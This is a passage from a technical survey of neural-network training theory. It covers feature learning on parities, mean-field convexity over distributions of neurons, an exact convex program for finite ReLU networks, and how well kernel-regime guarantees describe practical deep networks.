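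Daniely and Malach keep training both layers after this step. The loss at each step is convex in the output weights but changes slightly as the hidden weights move. They choose a step size small enough that one vector a* remains a good reference point for all these convex functions, much as Ji and Telgarsky use one reference point for a sequence of linearised networks.

The guaranteed loss includes terms of order k⁸/√q and qk/√d for a network with 2q neurons. For k = 7, both terms are at most 0.1 only if the network has more than 10¹⁵ neurons and the input has more than 10³⁴ coordinates, ignoring constants. *Quantifying the Benefit of Using Differentiable Learning over Tangent Kernels* (2021) also points out that the bound cannot be made arbitrarily small for a fixed d.

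The same advantage appears in an experiment with a network of ordinary size. The task was to decide whether the sum of three handwritten digits is even. A ReLU network with 512 neurons reached almost 80% accuracy, while random features and a version of the network restricted to the kernel regime barely beat chance.

Later work allows more general inputs. *A Theoretical Analysis on Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (2022) covers data for which one gradient step is not enough and a second improves the features. *Learning with Shallow Neural Networks on Cluster-Structured Features* (2026) considers inputs whose many coordinates reflect a few hidden variables. When the label was the parity of three such variables, the number of examples a network of 1,000 neurons needed stayed nearly constant as d grew. The result was similar on real gene activity data, where the accuracy curves for predicting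 cell types nearly coincided once the network used 200 or more genes.

An architecture can also supply the features, leaving only the convex fit of the output layer. Li, Zhang and Arora (2020), in *Why Are Convolutional Nets More Sample-Efficient than Fully-Connected Nets?*, use this to separate the two kinds of network in sample efficiency. The inputs are Gaussian, and the label depends on whether the first half of the coordinates has a larger sum of squares than the second half.

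Their convolutional network applies the same weight at every position, squares its inputs, and sums the squares within each half. With that weight frozen, only two output weights and a bias are left to train. The classes are separable using the two sums, so gradient descent on any suitable convex surrogate reaches zero training error, and the number of examples needed for a given test error does not depend on d.

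A fully connected network needs on the order of d² examples for the same task. Rotating all the inputs and hidden weights together leaves its outputs unchanged, and Gaussian initial weights favour no direction. Stochastic gradient descent therefore performs equally well on every rotated version of the task, so if it can learn one version, it can learn them all. Describing a rotation takes about d²/2 numbers. This lower bound holds at any width and depth, whether or not the hidden layer learns features. The convolutional network avoids this bound because its two pooling regions match the two halves exactly.

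### Parities that gradient descent cannot learn

Parities remain hard even with learned features. Any method that relies on limited-precision averages over the data, such as gradient descent with noisy gradients, needs on the order of d^k averages to learn every parity of k coordinates. The difficulty is computational, since about d examples are enough to find the parity when the labels have no noise. Each example gives a linear equation modulo 2, and Gaussian elimination solves the resulting system.

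A wider network can partly make up for imprecise gradients. According to *Representation Complexity Along Learning Trajectories* (2026), a network with k times "d choose k − 1" neurons can identify any parity of k coordinates from a single gradient, even if the error in each entry is as large as a constant that depends only on k. For d = 50 and k = 3, that is 3,675 neurons. A single neuron can also do this, but only if the error is less than half of a gap specific to that neuron.

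These lower bounds show that every method fails on some parity, but that parity may depend on the method, so they do not explain why networks fail on a particular one, such as the product of all d inputs. Shoshani and Shamir (2025), in *Hardness of Learning Fixed Parities with Neural Networks*, proved that gradient descent on a two-layer ReLU network fails on any fixed parity of k coordinates when k is large enough. They add Gaussian noise to every step, start from Gaussian weights and use the linear loss −y f(x). Unless the width or the number of steps is exponential in k, the expected loss stays within e^(−k/18) of zero, although a network with k + 1 neurons can reach −1.

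The failure comes from the initial weights. With random signs as weights, a neuron's activity can have a correlation of 0.04 with the product of 101 inputs. Shoshani and Shamir proved that with Gaussian weights, the typical correlation is below 0.00001. The gradients are then so small that the added noise dominates, and training amounts to a random walk.

For 1,000 neurons, a million steps and noise of variance 1, the theorem applies only to parities of more than about 2,100 coordinates, while in practice training fails on much smaller parities. The proof also depends on the linear loss, which keeps the distribution of the weights symmetric under rotation. It therefore does not directly cover the hinge or logistic loss.

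### How realistic the two stages are

The training covered by Barak and colleagues' theorem is impractical. Even for k = 2 and ε = 0.1, the theorem requires about 750,000 input coordinates, which in turn requires batches of more than 10¹¹ examples. Their experiments succeeded with 10 to 30 coordinates, ordinary random weights and batches as small as one example. They trained both layers together, and k = 3 caused no special difficulty.

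The loss in these experiments usually stayed flat for a long time and then dropped suddenly. The largest change in any hidden weight grew steadily during the plateau, which suggests that training was gradually strengthening the relevant coordinates. The sudden drop also resembles a random search finally succeeding, but a random search would sometimes succeed early, and none of a million runs did.

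Training one layer at a time can also fail where joint training works. Barak and colleagues give an example with a deeper network and polynomial activations, in which joint training reached nearly perfect accuracy on a parity but layer-by-layer training did no better than guessing.

Different analyses have removed different restrictions:

| Analysis | Hidden layer after the first step | Examples | Initial hidden weights |
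|---|---|---|---|
| Daniely and Malach | trained, but barely moves | exact expected gradients | −1, 0 or 1 |
| Barak and colleagues | frozen | fresh batches of order d^k | −1 or 1 |
| Damian and colleagues | frozen, with new biases | same data in both stages | Gaussian |
| Braun and Imaizumi | trained with the output layer | fresh batches of order d | uniform on a small sphere |

The first three also start with pairs of neurons that cancel each other, though Damian and colleagues say that small random weights would also work. A large first step is still common. In *Can Neural Networks Achieve Optimal Computational-statistical Tradeoff?* (2026), the step is effectively infinite, so the new weights are the normalised gradient. Two such steps on fresh data are enough to find a sparse relevant direction, and the number of examples needed matches a lower bound for methods based on limited-precision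 averages.

The last row of the table refers to *Neuron Block Dynamics for XOR Classification with Zero-Margin* (Braun and Imaizumi, 2026). They train both layers together by ordinary stochastic gradient descent on the logistic loss, with many small steps. The inputs are Gaussian and the label depends on the sign of x₁x₂, so some examples lie arbitrarily close to the boundary between the classes. They build on Glasgow's 2024 proof for XOR with inputs of ±1. They use on the order of d examples in total, up to logarithmic factors, compared with about d² for the tangent kernel on noisy XOR.

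The proof has no convex second stage. While the network's output is small, the logistic loss is almost linear in it, so the neurons hardly affect each other. Each neuron grows fastest along one diagonal of the plane of x₁ and x₂, and the sign of its output weight determines which one. At first, every step multiplies the neuron's component along this diagonal by about 1 + 0.25η. This component starts out about √d times smaller than the whole weight vector, so for d = 10,000 it needs about 18/η steps to grow as large as the rest of the vector.

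The neurons end up in four groups, one for each direction along the two diagonals. Once the output is no longer small, the proof tracks the average size of each group instead of individual neurons and shows that the groups stay balanced.

Joint training gives a weaker guarantee. The bound on the expected loss falls only like 1/√(ln ln d), which is still 0.62 for a million dimensions, ignoring constants. Examples near the boundary cause this slow rate. Braun and Imaizumi proved that, for inputs at least a fixed distance from the boundary, the probability that the trained network is correct approaches 1 much faster.

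## Convex problems over whole distributions of neurons

In the two-stage proofs, the second stage is convex because the hidden neurons are fixed. If the network already contained every possible neuron, the problem would be convex from the start, because training would only have to choose the output weights. This idea leads to describing a network as a distribution over neurons. The training loss is convex in that distribution, even though both layers learn. Researchers have used this approach to prove convergence theorems for very wide networks and to derive an exact convex program for networks of ordinary size.

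### The output is linear in the distribution

Take the network with the factor 1/m and train both layers. Write θ = (a, w) for the weights of one neuron and φ(x; θ) = aσ(w·x) for its contribution. If μ is the distribution that gives each of the m neurons probability 1/m, the output is

f_μ(x) = ∫ φ(x; θ) dμ(θ).

The same formula defines a network for any distribution μ, including continuous ones, which correspond to infinite width. The output is linear in μ, even though it is non-linear in θ. A mixture (1 − t)μ + tν therefore outputs (1 − t)f_μ(x) + t f_ν(x), so if the loss is convex in the output, its average L(μ) is convex in μ.

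Mixing two distributions keeps the neurons of both networks. An equal mixture of two 100-neuron networks has 200 neurons and outputs the average of their predictions. Averaging the weights instead can cancel neurons, as it did for (1, −1) and (−1, 1). Those two weight vectors now give the same distribution, because the order of the neurons doesn't affect it.

For the squared loss, Mei, Montanari and Nguyen (2018) proved in *A Mean Field View of the Landscape of Two-Layer Neural Networks* that the best network with m neurons has an expected loss within K/m of the minimum over all distributions of neurons. K is the mean squared contribution of a neuron drawn from the best distribution. If K = 5, the best network with 1,000 neurons has an expected loss at most 0.005 above that minimum.

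### Adding one neuron at a time

The convex view is older than the mean-field theorems. In *Convex Neural Networks* (2006), Bengio, Le Roux and colleagues considered a network with one output weight for every possible neuron. They added a penalty of κ times the sum of the absolute output weights, which sets most of the weights to zero. With the hinge loss, some optimal solution uses at most n + 1 neurons.

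Their algorithm adds neurons one at a time. It computes the derivative q_i of the loss with respect to the output on each example and searches for the neuron h with the largest |Σ q_i h(x_i)|. If this maximum is below κ, no new neuron can lower the objective to first order, so the network is globally optimal by convexity. Otherwise the algorithm adds the neuron and refits all the output weights.

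The hard part is the search, which for neurons that output +1 or −1 means finding the linear classifier with the smallest weighted number of errors. This takes about n³ steps for two-dimensional inputs and is NP-hard in general. On a toy dataset, an approximate search did not reach the optimum, but the algorithm came close when it also adjusted the hidden weights by gradient descent. In the convex problem, moving a neuron from v to v′ sets the output weight of v to zero and transfers its old value to v′.

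In *Breaking the Curse of Dimensionality with Convex Neural Networks*, Bach (2014) analysed the statistical benefit of penalizing the absolute values of the output weights. If k ReLU neurons generate the target, the bound on the excess loss is of order k√d/√n, compared with n^(−1/(d+3)) for a target without such structure. For d = 100, k = 5 and a million examples, these bounds are 0.05 and 0.87, ignoring constants and logarithms. Penalizing squared output weights would instead give a kernel method with fixed features, whose function space generally does not contain even a single neuron. But Bach found no polynomial-time algorithm for the convex problem, because adding the best ReLU neuron is again NP-hard.

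### Why convexity in the distribution is not enough

Gradient descent sidesteps the search by moving the neurons it has. Mei and colleagues proved that stochastic gradient descent on fresh examples approaches a partial differential equation for the distribution μ_t as the width grows and the step size shrinks. Let Ψ(θ; μ) be the rate at which L changes when a little mass appears at θ:

Ψ(θ; μ) = E[ ℓ′(f_μ(x)) φ(x; θ) ],

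where ℓ′ is the derivative of the loss with respect to the output. Each neuron moves downhill on Ψ, which itself changes as the neurons move.

The distribution is optimal if every neuron is at a global minimum of Ψ. Training stops whenever the gradient of Ψ is zero at every neuron, which also happens at local minima and on flat regions. Convexity guarantees that the loss falls along the straight line from the current distribution to the best one. But moving along that line removes mass from some places and adds it in others, while gradient descent can only move mass along continuous paths.

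In the two-neuron example that started at (1, 1), training gets stuck at (½, ½), with an average squared loss of ½. The best distribution has half its mass at w = 1 and half at w = −1. Moving a fraction t of the way towards it in a straight line lowers the loss to (1 − t)²/2, so t = 0.1 gives 0.405. That move requires some neurons to jump to a negative weight, which gradient descent cannot make them do because Ψ is flat for every positive w. Extra neurons would not help if they also started at positive weights.

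Mei and colleagues also found that training could fail in a larger network, with 800 neurons and 320-dimensional inputs. The two classes were Gaussians with the same mean and standard deviations of 0.5 and 1.5, and the activation first decreased and then increased. Stochastic gradient descent reached a low loss with one scale of initial weights and a high loss with another, and the differential equation predicted both outcomes. For a related activation that never decreases, they proved that training gets close to the optimum in high dimensions when the numbers of neurons and examples are both proportional to the input dimension d.

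### Neurons in every direction

Chizat and Bach (2018), in *On the Global Convergence of Gradient Descent for Over-parameterized Models*, proved that infinitely wide networks avoid these traps under the following conditions:

- The loss is convex and smooth in the output.
- Multiplying all of a neuron's weights by c > 0 multiplies its contribution by c². This holds for aσ(w·x) with a ReLU. Any penalty on the weights must scale in the same way.
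- The initial neurons cover every direction. More precisely, every continuous path from some small sphere around the origin to some larger one must meet the support of μ₀. A uniform distribution on a sphere between them satisfies this.
- The distribution μ_t converges as training continues.

The limit is then a global minimiser of the objective. For finite networks, the objective approaches the same minimum as the width and the training time both go to infinity, however fast one grows relative to the other. (The theorem also has a technical regularity condition, which Chizat and Bach expect to matter little in practice.)

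The proof uses the scaling property to work around the restriction that neurons cannot jump. If μ is not optimal, Ψ is negative for some unit vector u. Since Ψ(cu; μ) = c²Ψ(u; μ), a neuron pointing in that direction moves outwards, and its length grows like e^(2|Ψ|t) while Ψ(u; μ) stays roughly constant. Its contribution grows like e^(4|Ψ|t), which has the same effect as adding mass in that direction. With Ψ = −0.05, a contribution of one millionth reaches 1 after about 69 units of time. The argument only requires some neuron to point in approximately the right direction. The condition on the initial distribution guarantees that such a neuron exists at all times, because a continuous flow cannot tear a hole in a closed surface. The start at (1, 1) does not satisfy this condition.

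No finite set of neurons can satisfy the condition exactly, and the theorem gives neither a sufficient width nor a training time. It also assumes convergence, which Chizat and Bach could not prove under interesting conditions. For ordinary ReLU networks, the flow is not well defined because the gradient jumps at the kink. The theorem instead covers a version with fixed output signs in which each hidden weight θ_i enters as θ_i|θ_i|. A second theorem, for sigmoid activations, requires training to start with output weights of zero and hidden weights spread over the whole space.

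In a two-dimensional experiment with ordinary ReLU neurons, a four-neuron network generated the labels. Training failed with 5 neurons and succeeded with 10 and with 100. On several synthetic problems, gradient descent needed only slightly more neurons than the target had, whereas fitting only the output weights of a fixed grid of neurons requires a number of neurons that grows exponentially with the dimension.

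### How long a finite network follows the infinite one

Applying such a theorem to a finite network requires a bound on the gap between the network and its infinite-width limit during training. For m neurons with D weights each and small enough steps, Mei and colleagues give a bound of order e^(CT)·√(D/m) after training time T, up to logarithmic factors. To keep this bound small, the width m must grow like De^(2CT), which is about 500 million times D if C = 1 and T = 10. *Mean-field theory of two-layers neural networks* (2019) removed the dependence on the dimension in some settings, but estimates of this type still grow exponentially with time.

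*Uniform-in-Time Weak Propagation-of-Chaos in Shallow Neural Networks* (Glasgow and Bruna, 2026) gives a condition under which the gap between the finite and infinite networks stays small forever. The proof tracks the distance between each neuron and its counterpart in the infinite network. The interaction between neurons damps these distances. Non-convexity can amplify them, but only at a rate proportional to the prediction error √L_t, where L_t is the excess squared loss of the infinite network. The total amplification is therefore at most exponential in ∫√L_t dt, which is finite if L_t falls like t^(−c) with c > 2.

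If the integral is also at most of order log d, the mean squared difference between the two networks' outputs never exceeds a polynomial in d times m^(−min(1, c/6)). For c = 3, making this bound ten times smaller requires a hundred times as many neurons. The numbers of neurons, examples and gradient steps needed to reach a loss of ε are then all polynomial in d and 1/ε.

The theorem assumes the decay rate of the infinite network. In experiments on synthetic problems, decay was often fast enough when the target distribution was smooth. Proofs of such rates are only beginning to appear. Glasgow and Bruna cite a 2026 result for ReLU networks that gives polynomial rates near the optimum, under smoothness assumptions. *Propagation of Chaos in One-hidden-layer Neural Networks beyond Logarithmic Time* (2025) had earlier dealt with long initial plateaus for targets that depend on a single direction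 of the input.

### Noise and an entropy term

Random noise removes the need for a special initial distribution, because it spreads some mass everywhere. Suppose every gradient step also adds Gaussian noise of variance 2λη to each weight, where η is the step size, and a penalty keeps the weights from drifting away. In the limit of infinite width and small steps, training then minimises

G(μ) = L(μ) + λ′E‖θ‖² + λ ∫ μ(θ) log μ(θ) dθ.

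The last integral is the negative entropy, which is large when the neurons are close together. G is strictly convex in μ, so it has at most one minimiser μ*. Mei and colleagues proved that, for smooth, bounded neurons, μ_t converges to μ* from any initial distribution with finite G. *The Geometry of Statistical Feature Learning in Mean-Field Langevin Dynamics* (2026) proves the same kind of convergence for full-batch training with the squared loss.

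The speed follows from a PL inequality in the space of distributions. Let μ̂_t be the distribution proportional to exp(−(Ψ(θ; μ_t) + λ′‖θ‖²)/λ), where the neurons would settle if Ψ stopped changing. Three facts combine:

1. G falls at the rate λ²I, where I is the average of ‖∇ log(μ_t/μ̂_t)‖² over the neurons. This plays the part of the squared gradient norm.
2. A log-Sobolev inequality with constant α says that the relative entropy KL(μ_t‖μ̂_t), a measure of how much the two distributions differ, is at most I/(2α).
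3. Convexity of L in μ implies that G(μ_t) − G(μ*) is at most λ·KL(μ_t‖μ̂_t).

Together they give

dG/dt ≤ −2αλ(G(μ_t) − G(μ*)),

so the excess falls at least as fast as e^(−2αλt).

The exponential rate hides a very small constant. Nitanda, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Propagation of Chaos for Mean-Field Langevin Dynamics*, give an explicit value for networks with bounded neurons, when the gradient of the loss with respect to a neuron's weights has length at most R′:

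α = (2λ′/λ) · exp( −R′²/(2λλ′) − 4R′/√(2λλ′) ).

With λ′ = R′ = 1, the guaranteed times are:

| Noise level λ | Time to reduce the excess tenfold |
|---|---|
| 1 | 16 |
| 0.1 | 650,000 |
| 0.01 | 6 × 10³³ |

A large λ does not solve the problem, because the entropy term moves the minimiser away from the lowest loss. In the analysis of Mei and colleagues, this raises the loss by up to a constant times λD. With D = 10 weights per neuron, λ has to be about 0.01 to keep the increase to 0.1, ignoring the constant.

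The newest bounds require far fewer neurons. The m-neuron bound of Nitanda and colleagues has the same exponential rate plus an error of order 1/m that does not depend on α, while bounds from 2022 and 2023 had an error of order λ/(αm). With the α above and λ = 0.01, λ/α is about 5 × 10²⁹, so the older bounds require roughly that many times more neurons for the same error. *Towards a Unified Analysis of Neural Networks in Nonparametric Instrumental Variable Regression* (2025) calls the newer results the state of the art. The original theorem of Mei and colleagues was weaker than all of these bounds. Its proof suggests a training time of e^(O(D)) and requires a width exponential in that time. With all constants equal to 1 and D = 10, the time is about 22,000 and the width has more than 9,500 digits.

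The running time remains exponential in 1/λ, and Glasgow and Bruna point out that noise often just moves the exponential cost from the width to the running time. Tsipory and colleagues avoid the log-Sobolev constant by starting from the Gaussian distribution that the noise and the weight penalty alone would produce. They prove that very unlikely sets of weights then stay unlikely. In one case of their inequality, a set with probability p at the start has probability at most

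√(E e^(2L₀)) · p^(1/(1+β))

at any later time, where L₀ is the initial loss and 1/β is the noise level. For β = 1,000, keeping the second factor below 0.001 requires p to be below about 10^(−3003). The probability of a badly conditioned tangent kernel at the start falls exponentially with the width, which explains why their required width grows in proportion to β. The rate at which the loss approaches its floor does not depend on the noise level.

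The convexity argument extends to other models whose output is linear in a distribution of parameters. *A Mean-Field Theory of Transformers* (2026) applies it to a single attention layer, the component that lets a language model combine information from different words. If the context is fixed and a log-Sobolev inequality holds along the training path, training converges exponentially fast to the global minimum.

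### An exact convex program for finite ReLU networks

A ReLU network on n examples does not need a distribution over infinitely many neurons, because the examples divide all possible neurons into finitely many groups. Pilanci and Ergen (2020), in *Neural Networks are Convex Regularizers*, used this to write the training problem as a finite convex program. Let X be the matrix whose rows are the inputs, and let σ act on each entry of a vector. A network with hidden weights u_j and output weights a_j minimises

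½‖Σ a_j σ(Xu_j) − y‖² + (κ/2) Σ (‖u_j‖² + a_j²),

where the second term is weight decay. Pilanci and Ergen use duality, but three elementary steps lead to the same program.

We can remove each neuron's scale because doubling u_j and halving a_j leaves the output unchanged. An optimal network therefore has the split with the smallest penalty. Since ½(‖u_j‖² + a_j²) is at least ‖u_j‖|a_j|, with equality when ‖u_j‖ = |a_j|, that penalty is κ‖u_j‖|a_j|. With v_j = |a_j|u_j, the neuron contributes σ(Xv_j) or −σ(Xv_j), depending on the sign of a_j, and its penalty is κ‖v_j‖.

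We can list the possible activation patterns, which are the subsets of examples on which a neuron can be active. For each pattern, let D be the diagonal matrix with a 1 for each active example and a 0 for each inactive one. Then σ(Xv) = DXv, which is linear in v among vectors with the same pattern. These vectors form a convex cone, defined by x_i·v ≥ 0 on the active examples and x_i·v ≤ 0 on the others.

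Two neurons with the same pattern and the same output sign can be merged into a single neuron whose vector is the sum of theirs. This leaves the outputs on the training set unchanged and, by the triangle inequality, does not increase the regularization penalty. Each pattern therefore needs at most one neuron with positive sign, v_i, and one with negative sign, w_i.

For patterns D_1, …, D_P, the training problem becomes

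minimise ½‖Σ D_i X(v_i − w_i) − y‖² + κ Σ (‖v_i‖ + ‖w_i‖),

with v_i and w_i restricted to the cone of pattern i. The output on the training set is linear in these vectors and the constraints are linear, so the program is convex. The penalty now contains lengths instead of squared lengths. Statisticians call it a group penalty, and it tends to set whole vectors to zero, so the solution selects a few patterns and gives each its own linear model. The columns of D_iX are the features that a neuron with pattern i has in the linearised network. The kernel regime uses the patterns that happen to exist at initialisation, whereas this program chooses among all of them.

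The convex problem has the same minimum as the original if the network has at least as many neurons as there are non-zero vectors in some solution of the convex problem, and n + 1 neurons are always enough. Each non-zero vector v in such a solution gives one neuron with weights u = v/√‖v‖ and a = √‖v‖, except that a is −√‖v‖ if the vector is one of the w_i. The method also works for other convex losses.

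In the example with label 1 at x = 1 and x = −1, there are two patterns, one for each sign of the hidden weight. With κ = 0.1, the solution is v₁ = 0.9 and v₂ = −0.9, where the objective is 0.19. Gradient descent started with only positive hidden and output weights can reach at best v₁ = 0.9 and v₂ = 0, where the objective is 0.595.

### Counting the patterns

Each input x_i defines a hyperplane x_i·v = 0 in the space of hidden weights, and the patterns correspond to the regions between these hyperplanes. In a plane, ten lines through the origin make 20 sectors. If the inputs span r dimensions, the number of patterns satisfies

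P ≤ 2 · Σ C(n − 1, k), with k running from 0 to r − 1,

where C(n − 1, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n − 1. The program has 2dP variables and 2nP linear constraints. For d = r, the bound gives:

| Examples n | Rank r | Patterns P | Variables |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2 | 20 | 80 |
| 100 | 3 | 9,902 | 59,412 |
| 1,000 | 10 | about 5 × 10²¹ | about 10²³ |

For a fixed rank r, the running time is polynomial in n. A standard interior-point solver takes on the order of d³r³(n/r)^(3r) operations, or about 4 × 10¹⁶ for the second row. The best earlier exact method searched the patterns of all m neurons jointly, which takes on the order of 2^m·n^(dm) operations, or 10⁶³ for ten neurons on the same data. The exponential dependence on the dimension is unavoidable unless P = NP, even for a network with two neurons.

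*Implicit Convex Regularizers of CNN Architectures* (Ergen and Pilanci, 2020) extended this approach to convolutional networks, where each neuron processes only a small patch of the input at a time. The rank in the bound is then at most the number of weights in a filter, so for a fixed filter size the running time is polynomial in the number of examples and the input dimension. The polynomial can still be enormous. A thousand 32 × 32 greyscale images contain 900,000 patches of 3 × 3 pixels, and the bound on the number of patterns is about 2 × 10⁴³.

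A practical alternative is to solve the program with only a sample of the patterns, which Pilanci and Ergen obtain by drawing random vectors u and recording which examples each one activates. Every solution still corresponds to a real network, but the global minimum may require a pattern that the sample missed. In their experiments, this approximation often did better than ordinary training. They also expect that solvers faster than interior-point methods can be developed, because the program resembles the group lasso, a well-studied regression method. ICLR Blogposts' *The Hidden Convex Optimization Landscape of Two-Layer ReLU Networks*, an introduction to this line of work, cautions that the convex problem may not yet replace the non-convex one.

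### Checking a trained network

The program also offers a way to check a network that gradient descent has trained. Take any vector r with one entry per example for which |r·σ(Xu)| ≤ κ for every u of length at most 1. By duality, no network can then have an objective below

½‖y‖² − ½‖y − r‖².

A natural choice for r is the vector of residuals y − f, shrunk if necessary to meet the condition. In the example, the optimal network has residuals (0.1, 0.1), which already meet it. The bound is 0.19, which equals the network's objective, so the network is globally optimal. The network stuck on one side has residuals (0.1, 1). Dividing them by 10 to meet the condition gives a bound of 0.105, far below the network's objective of 0.595, so the check does not certify that this network is optimal.

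Verifying the condition requires finding the neuron that correlates most strongly with the residuals, the same search that made Bengio and colleagues' insertion step hard. Given a list of patterns, this search splits into two small convex problems per pattern, one for each sign. Solving them takes less computation than solving the full program, but the number of problems still grows with P.

None of this proves that gradient descent finds the optimum. Pilanci and Ergen show that the global optima of the program are stationary points of the original objective, but that objective can have other stationary points too. At the stuck network, moving v₂ away from zero would lower the convex objective, but gradient descent on the weights cannot do this because no neuron has the second pattern. A wide random network starts with many patterns, but for the problem in the last row of the table, having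 a neuron in every pattern could take 5 × 10²¹ neurons. Chizat and Bach's success with 10 neurons suggests that complete coverage is often unnecessary, since neurons can change patterns during training.

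## Where wide-network guarantees fail to describe deep networks

In the theorems for very wide networks, the weights stay close to their initial values, the tangent kernel hardly changes and the loss falls at every step. Experiments can test whether deep networks of practical size train this way. In this section, f(w) is the training loss and L is the number of layers.

### Scale makes training lazy

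Width is only one way into the kernel regime. Chizat and colleagues showed that essentially any smooth model enters it if its output starts at zero and a large factor α multiplies that output. Write N(w) for the vector of the model's outputs on the training set, and DN and D²N for its first and second derivatives. With the squared loss, the loss can fall a long way before the first derivatives change much if

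κ = ‖N(w₀) − y‖ · ‖D²N(w₀)‖ / ‖DN(w₀)‖²

is much smaller than 1. Replacing N by αN multiplies both derivatives by α, so κ shrinks like 1/α as long as the initial error stays bounded.

A model with a single weight can be lazy if its output is scaled up, so laziness does not require width. Let N(w) = w² − 1, start at w = 1, and fit αN(w) to a target of 1, which requires α(w² − 1) = 1. With α = 1, the weight has to move to 1.41, and the model's derivative grows by 41%. With α = 100, the weight only has to move to 1.005, and the derivative grows by 0.5%.

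Large initial weights also make a network behave like its linearisation. In a ReLU network with L layers and no biases, doubling every weight multiplies the output by 2^L. Chizat and colleagues trained 50 neurons on 1,000 examples in 100 dimensions, with labels from a three-neuron network. The test loss rose with the size of the initial weights until it matched that of the linearised network. In another experiment, they varied the width m. The test loss rose with width when they scaled the output by 1/√m, but stayed fairly close to zero when they scaled it by 1/m.

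A lazy model with too few weights to fit its targets provably converges to a local minimum, which in general is not the global one. Lazy training never reaches any lower loss that may exist farther from the initial weights.

### Linearised networks on photographs

Chizat and colleagues then widened two convolutional networks that practitioners use on CIFAR-10, VGG-11 eightfold and ResNet-18 sevenfold, and trained each with α = 1 and with α = 10⁷. In the lazy runs (α = 10⁷), every ReLU neuron was active on the same inputs at the end of training as at the start.

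| Network | Training | Training accuracy | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wide VGG-11 | standard | 99.9% | 89.7% |
| Wide VGG-11 | lazy | 61.0% | 61.7% |
| Wide ResNet-18 | standard | 99.4% | 91.0% |
| Wide ResNet-18 | lazy | 55.0% | 56.7% |

Two older methods with fixed features had reached 82.3% and 84.2%, so the lazy networks were also worse than other linear models. Chizat and colleagues accept that wide enough networks become lazy, but claim that the networks that perform well are far from that limit.

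The size of the gap should be interpreted with care because the lazy networks did not fit their training data. An over-parameterised linear model can do so in principle, but this problem was so badly conditioned that gradient descent made little progress. *Finite Versus Infinite Neural Networks* (Lee, Schoenholz and colleagues, 2020) reports the same difficulty with a linearised convolutional network that used global average pooling, which averages each feature over all positions in the image. After more than ten million steps, the network's training accuracy was still below 90% and its test accuracy was about 70%. Pooling worsens the kernel's conditioning by a factor of about 1,024, the number of pixels, which makes the exponential convergence too slow to be of much use.

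### Kernels against trained networks

For the squared loss, one can skip the slow training and compute where it would end. An infinitely wide network that starts with zero output ends up predicting

Σ c_i K^∞(x, x_i), with c = (K^∞)⁻¹y.

*On Exact Computation with an Infinitely Wide Neural Net* (Arora, Du and colleagues, 2019) gives an efficient way to compute K^∞ for convolutional ReLU networks. It compares this kernel's accuracy on CIFAR-10 with that of finite networks with 1,024 channels per layer, trained without data augmentation or batch normalisation. The table gives test accuracies in per cent.

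| Layers | Network | Kernel | Network with pooling | Kernel with pooling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 60.0 | 64.5 | 63.8 | 70.5 |
| 4 | 60.2 | 65.5 | 80.9 | 75.9 |
| 6 | 64.1 | 66.0 | 83.8 | 76.7 |
| 11 | 69.5 | 65.9 | 82.9 | 77.4 |
| 21 | 75.6 | 64.1 | 83.3 | 77.1 |

The kernel is more accurate than the network at shallow depths and less accurate at large ones. Without pooling, going from 3 to 21 layers raises the network's accuracy by almost 16 points but doesn't improve the kernel's. The three-layer network without pooling never quite fit its training set, which makes the kernel look better in that comparison. With pooling, the network leads by five or six points at 11 and 21 layers. This gap is much smaller than the one that Chizat and colleagues found, which suggests that poor conditioning caused a good part of theirs. But the network's lead still counts against the idea that infinite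 width explains deep learning. Arora and colleagues concluded that finite width has benefits that theory in the kernel regime probably cannot capture.

Lee and colleagues repeated the comparison with many variations. Among fully connected networks trained with the squared loss and no data augmentation, no single network matched the kernel. Averaging the predictions of 64 networks with different initial weights closed the gap, so the single networks did worse mainly because their initial weights were random.

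Convolutional networks with pooling beat their kernels, but whitening the images, which removes correlations between pixels, raised the kernel's accuracy from 77.0% to 83.2%. In the same experiments, the best single network trained with the squared loss and no data augmentation reached 84.2%.

Ordinary training practices can also take a network out of the kernel regime. A convolutional network without pooling initially reached 60.7% accuracy, below the 66.8% of its kernel. Weight decay, early stopping and a larger step size together raised the network's accuracy to 77.5%.

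They also found that a simpler kernel, which describes an infinitely wide network with only its output layer trained, usually did better than the tangent kernel. The small movements of the hidden layers in the kernel regime therefore did not seem to help, at least on these image tasks.

Kernel methods have improved with scale. In *Kernel Regression with Infinite-Width Neural Networks on Millions of Examples*, Adlam, Lee and colleagues (2023) used augmentation to make the CIFAR-10 training set twenty times larger and reached 91.2% accuracy, a record for a pure kernel method. Chizat and colleagues' wide ResNet reached about the same accuracy with a deliberately simple training recipe. On protein and small-molecule prediction, Adlam and colleagues' kernels were competitive with the best methods of any kind. A fixed kernel can therefore be a strong predictor, but the CIFAR-10 comparisons are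 evidence against the idea that it describes how good convolutional networks get their accuracy.

### The kernel during training

Measuring the tangent kernel is a more direct test. For the squared loss, its non-zero eigenvalues match, up to scaling, those of the Gauss–Newton matrix, which approximates the Hessian. If the kernel stayed fixed, the sharpness (the Hessian's largest eigenvalue) would hardly change. But Cohen and colleagues (2021) found that the sharpness rose for most of training, which they call progressive sharpening. They cite earlier measurements by Kopitkov and Indelman (2020), in which the kernel's largest eigenvalue rose until it levelled off at 2/η.

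With the cross-entropy loss, the sharpness usually falls again near the end of training because the second derivative of the loss goes to zero as the margins grow. The largest kernel eigenvalue keeps rising during this time, so the fall in sharpness doesn't mean that the kernel has returned to its old value.

A growing largest eigenvalue contradicts the claim that the kernel is nearly constant, which the proofs use to bound the smallest eigenvalue from below, though it is compatible with the bound itself. The effect was weaker for wider networks, as the theory predicts, and also for shallower networks and easier tasks.

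### What the kernel limit still explains

The theorems for two-layer networks have been extended to deep ones. Arora and colleagues proved that a wide enough ReLU network with any number of hidden layers, trained to the end by gradient flow, makes almost the same prediction at any given test point as regression with the corresponding neural tangent kernel. This result identifies the function that training finds, whereas the earlier convergence theorems showed only that the training loss goes to zero. Any result about the kernel's test error then carries over to the network.

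The width must be polynomial in the number of examples, the depth and 1/λ₀, among other quantities. In the theorem, the network's output is also multiplied by a small factor so that it starts close to zero. By the scaling argument above, a small factor makes training less lazy, so the width must be larger to compensate.

Even at initialization, guaranteeing that the kernel is close to its infinite-width limit requires very wide layers. With H hidden layers, a width of order H⁶/ε⁴, up to a logarithmic factor, keeps each kernel entry within (H + 1)ε of its limit. Ignoring constants and the logarithm, an error of 0.1 per entry requires 160,000 neurons with one hidden layer and 1.5 × 10¹⁴ neurons per layer with ten.

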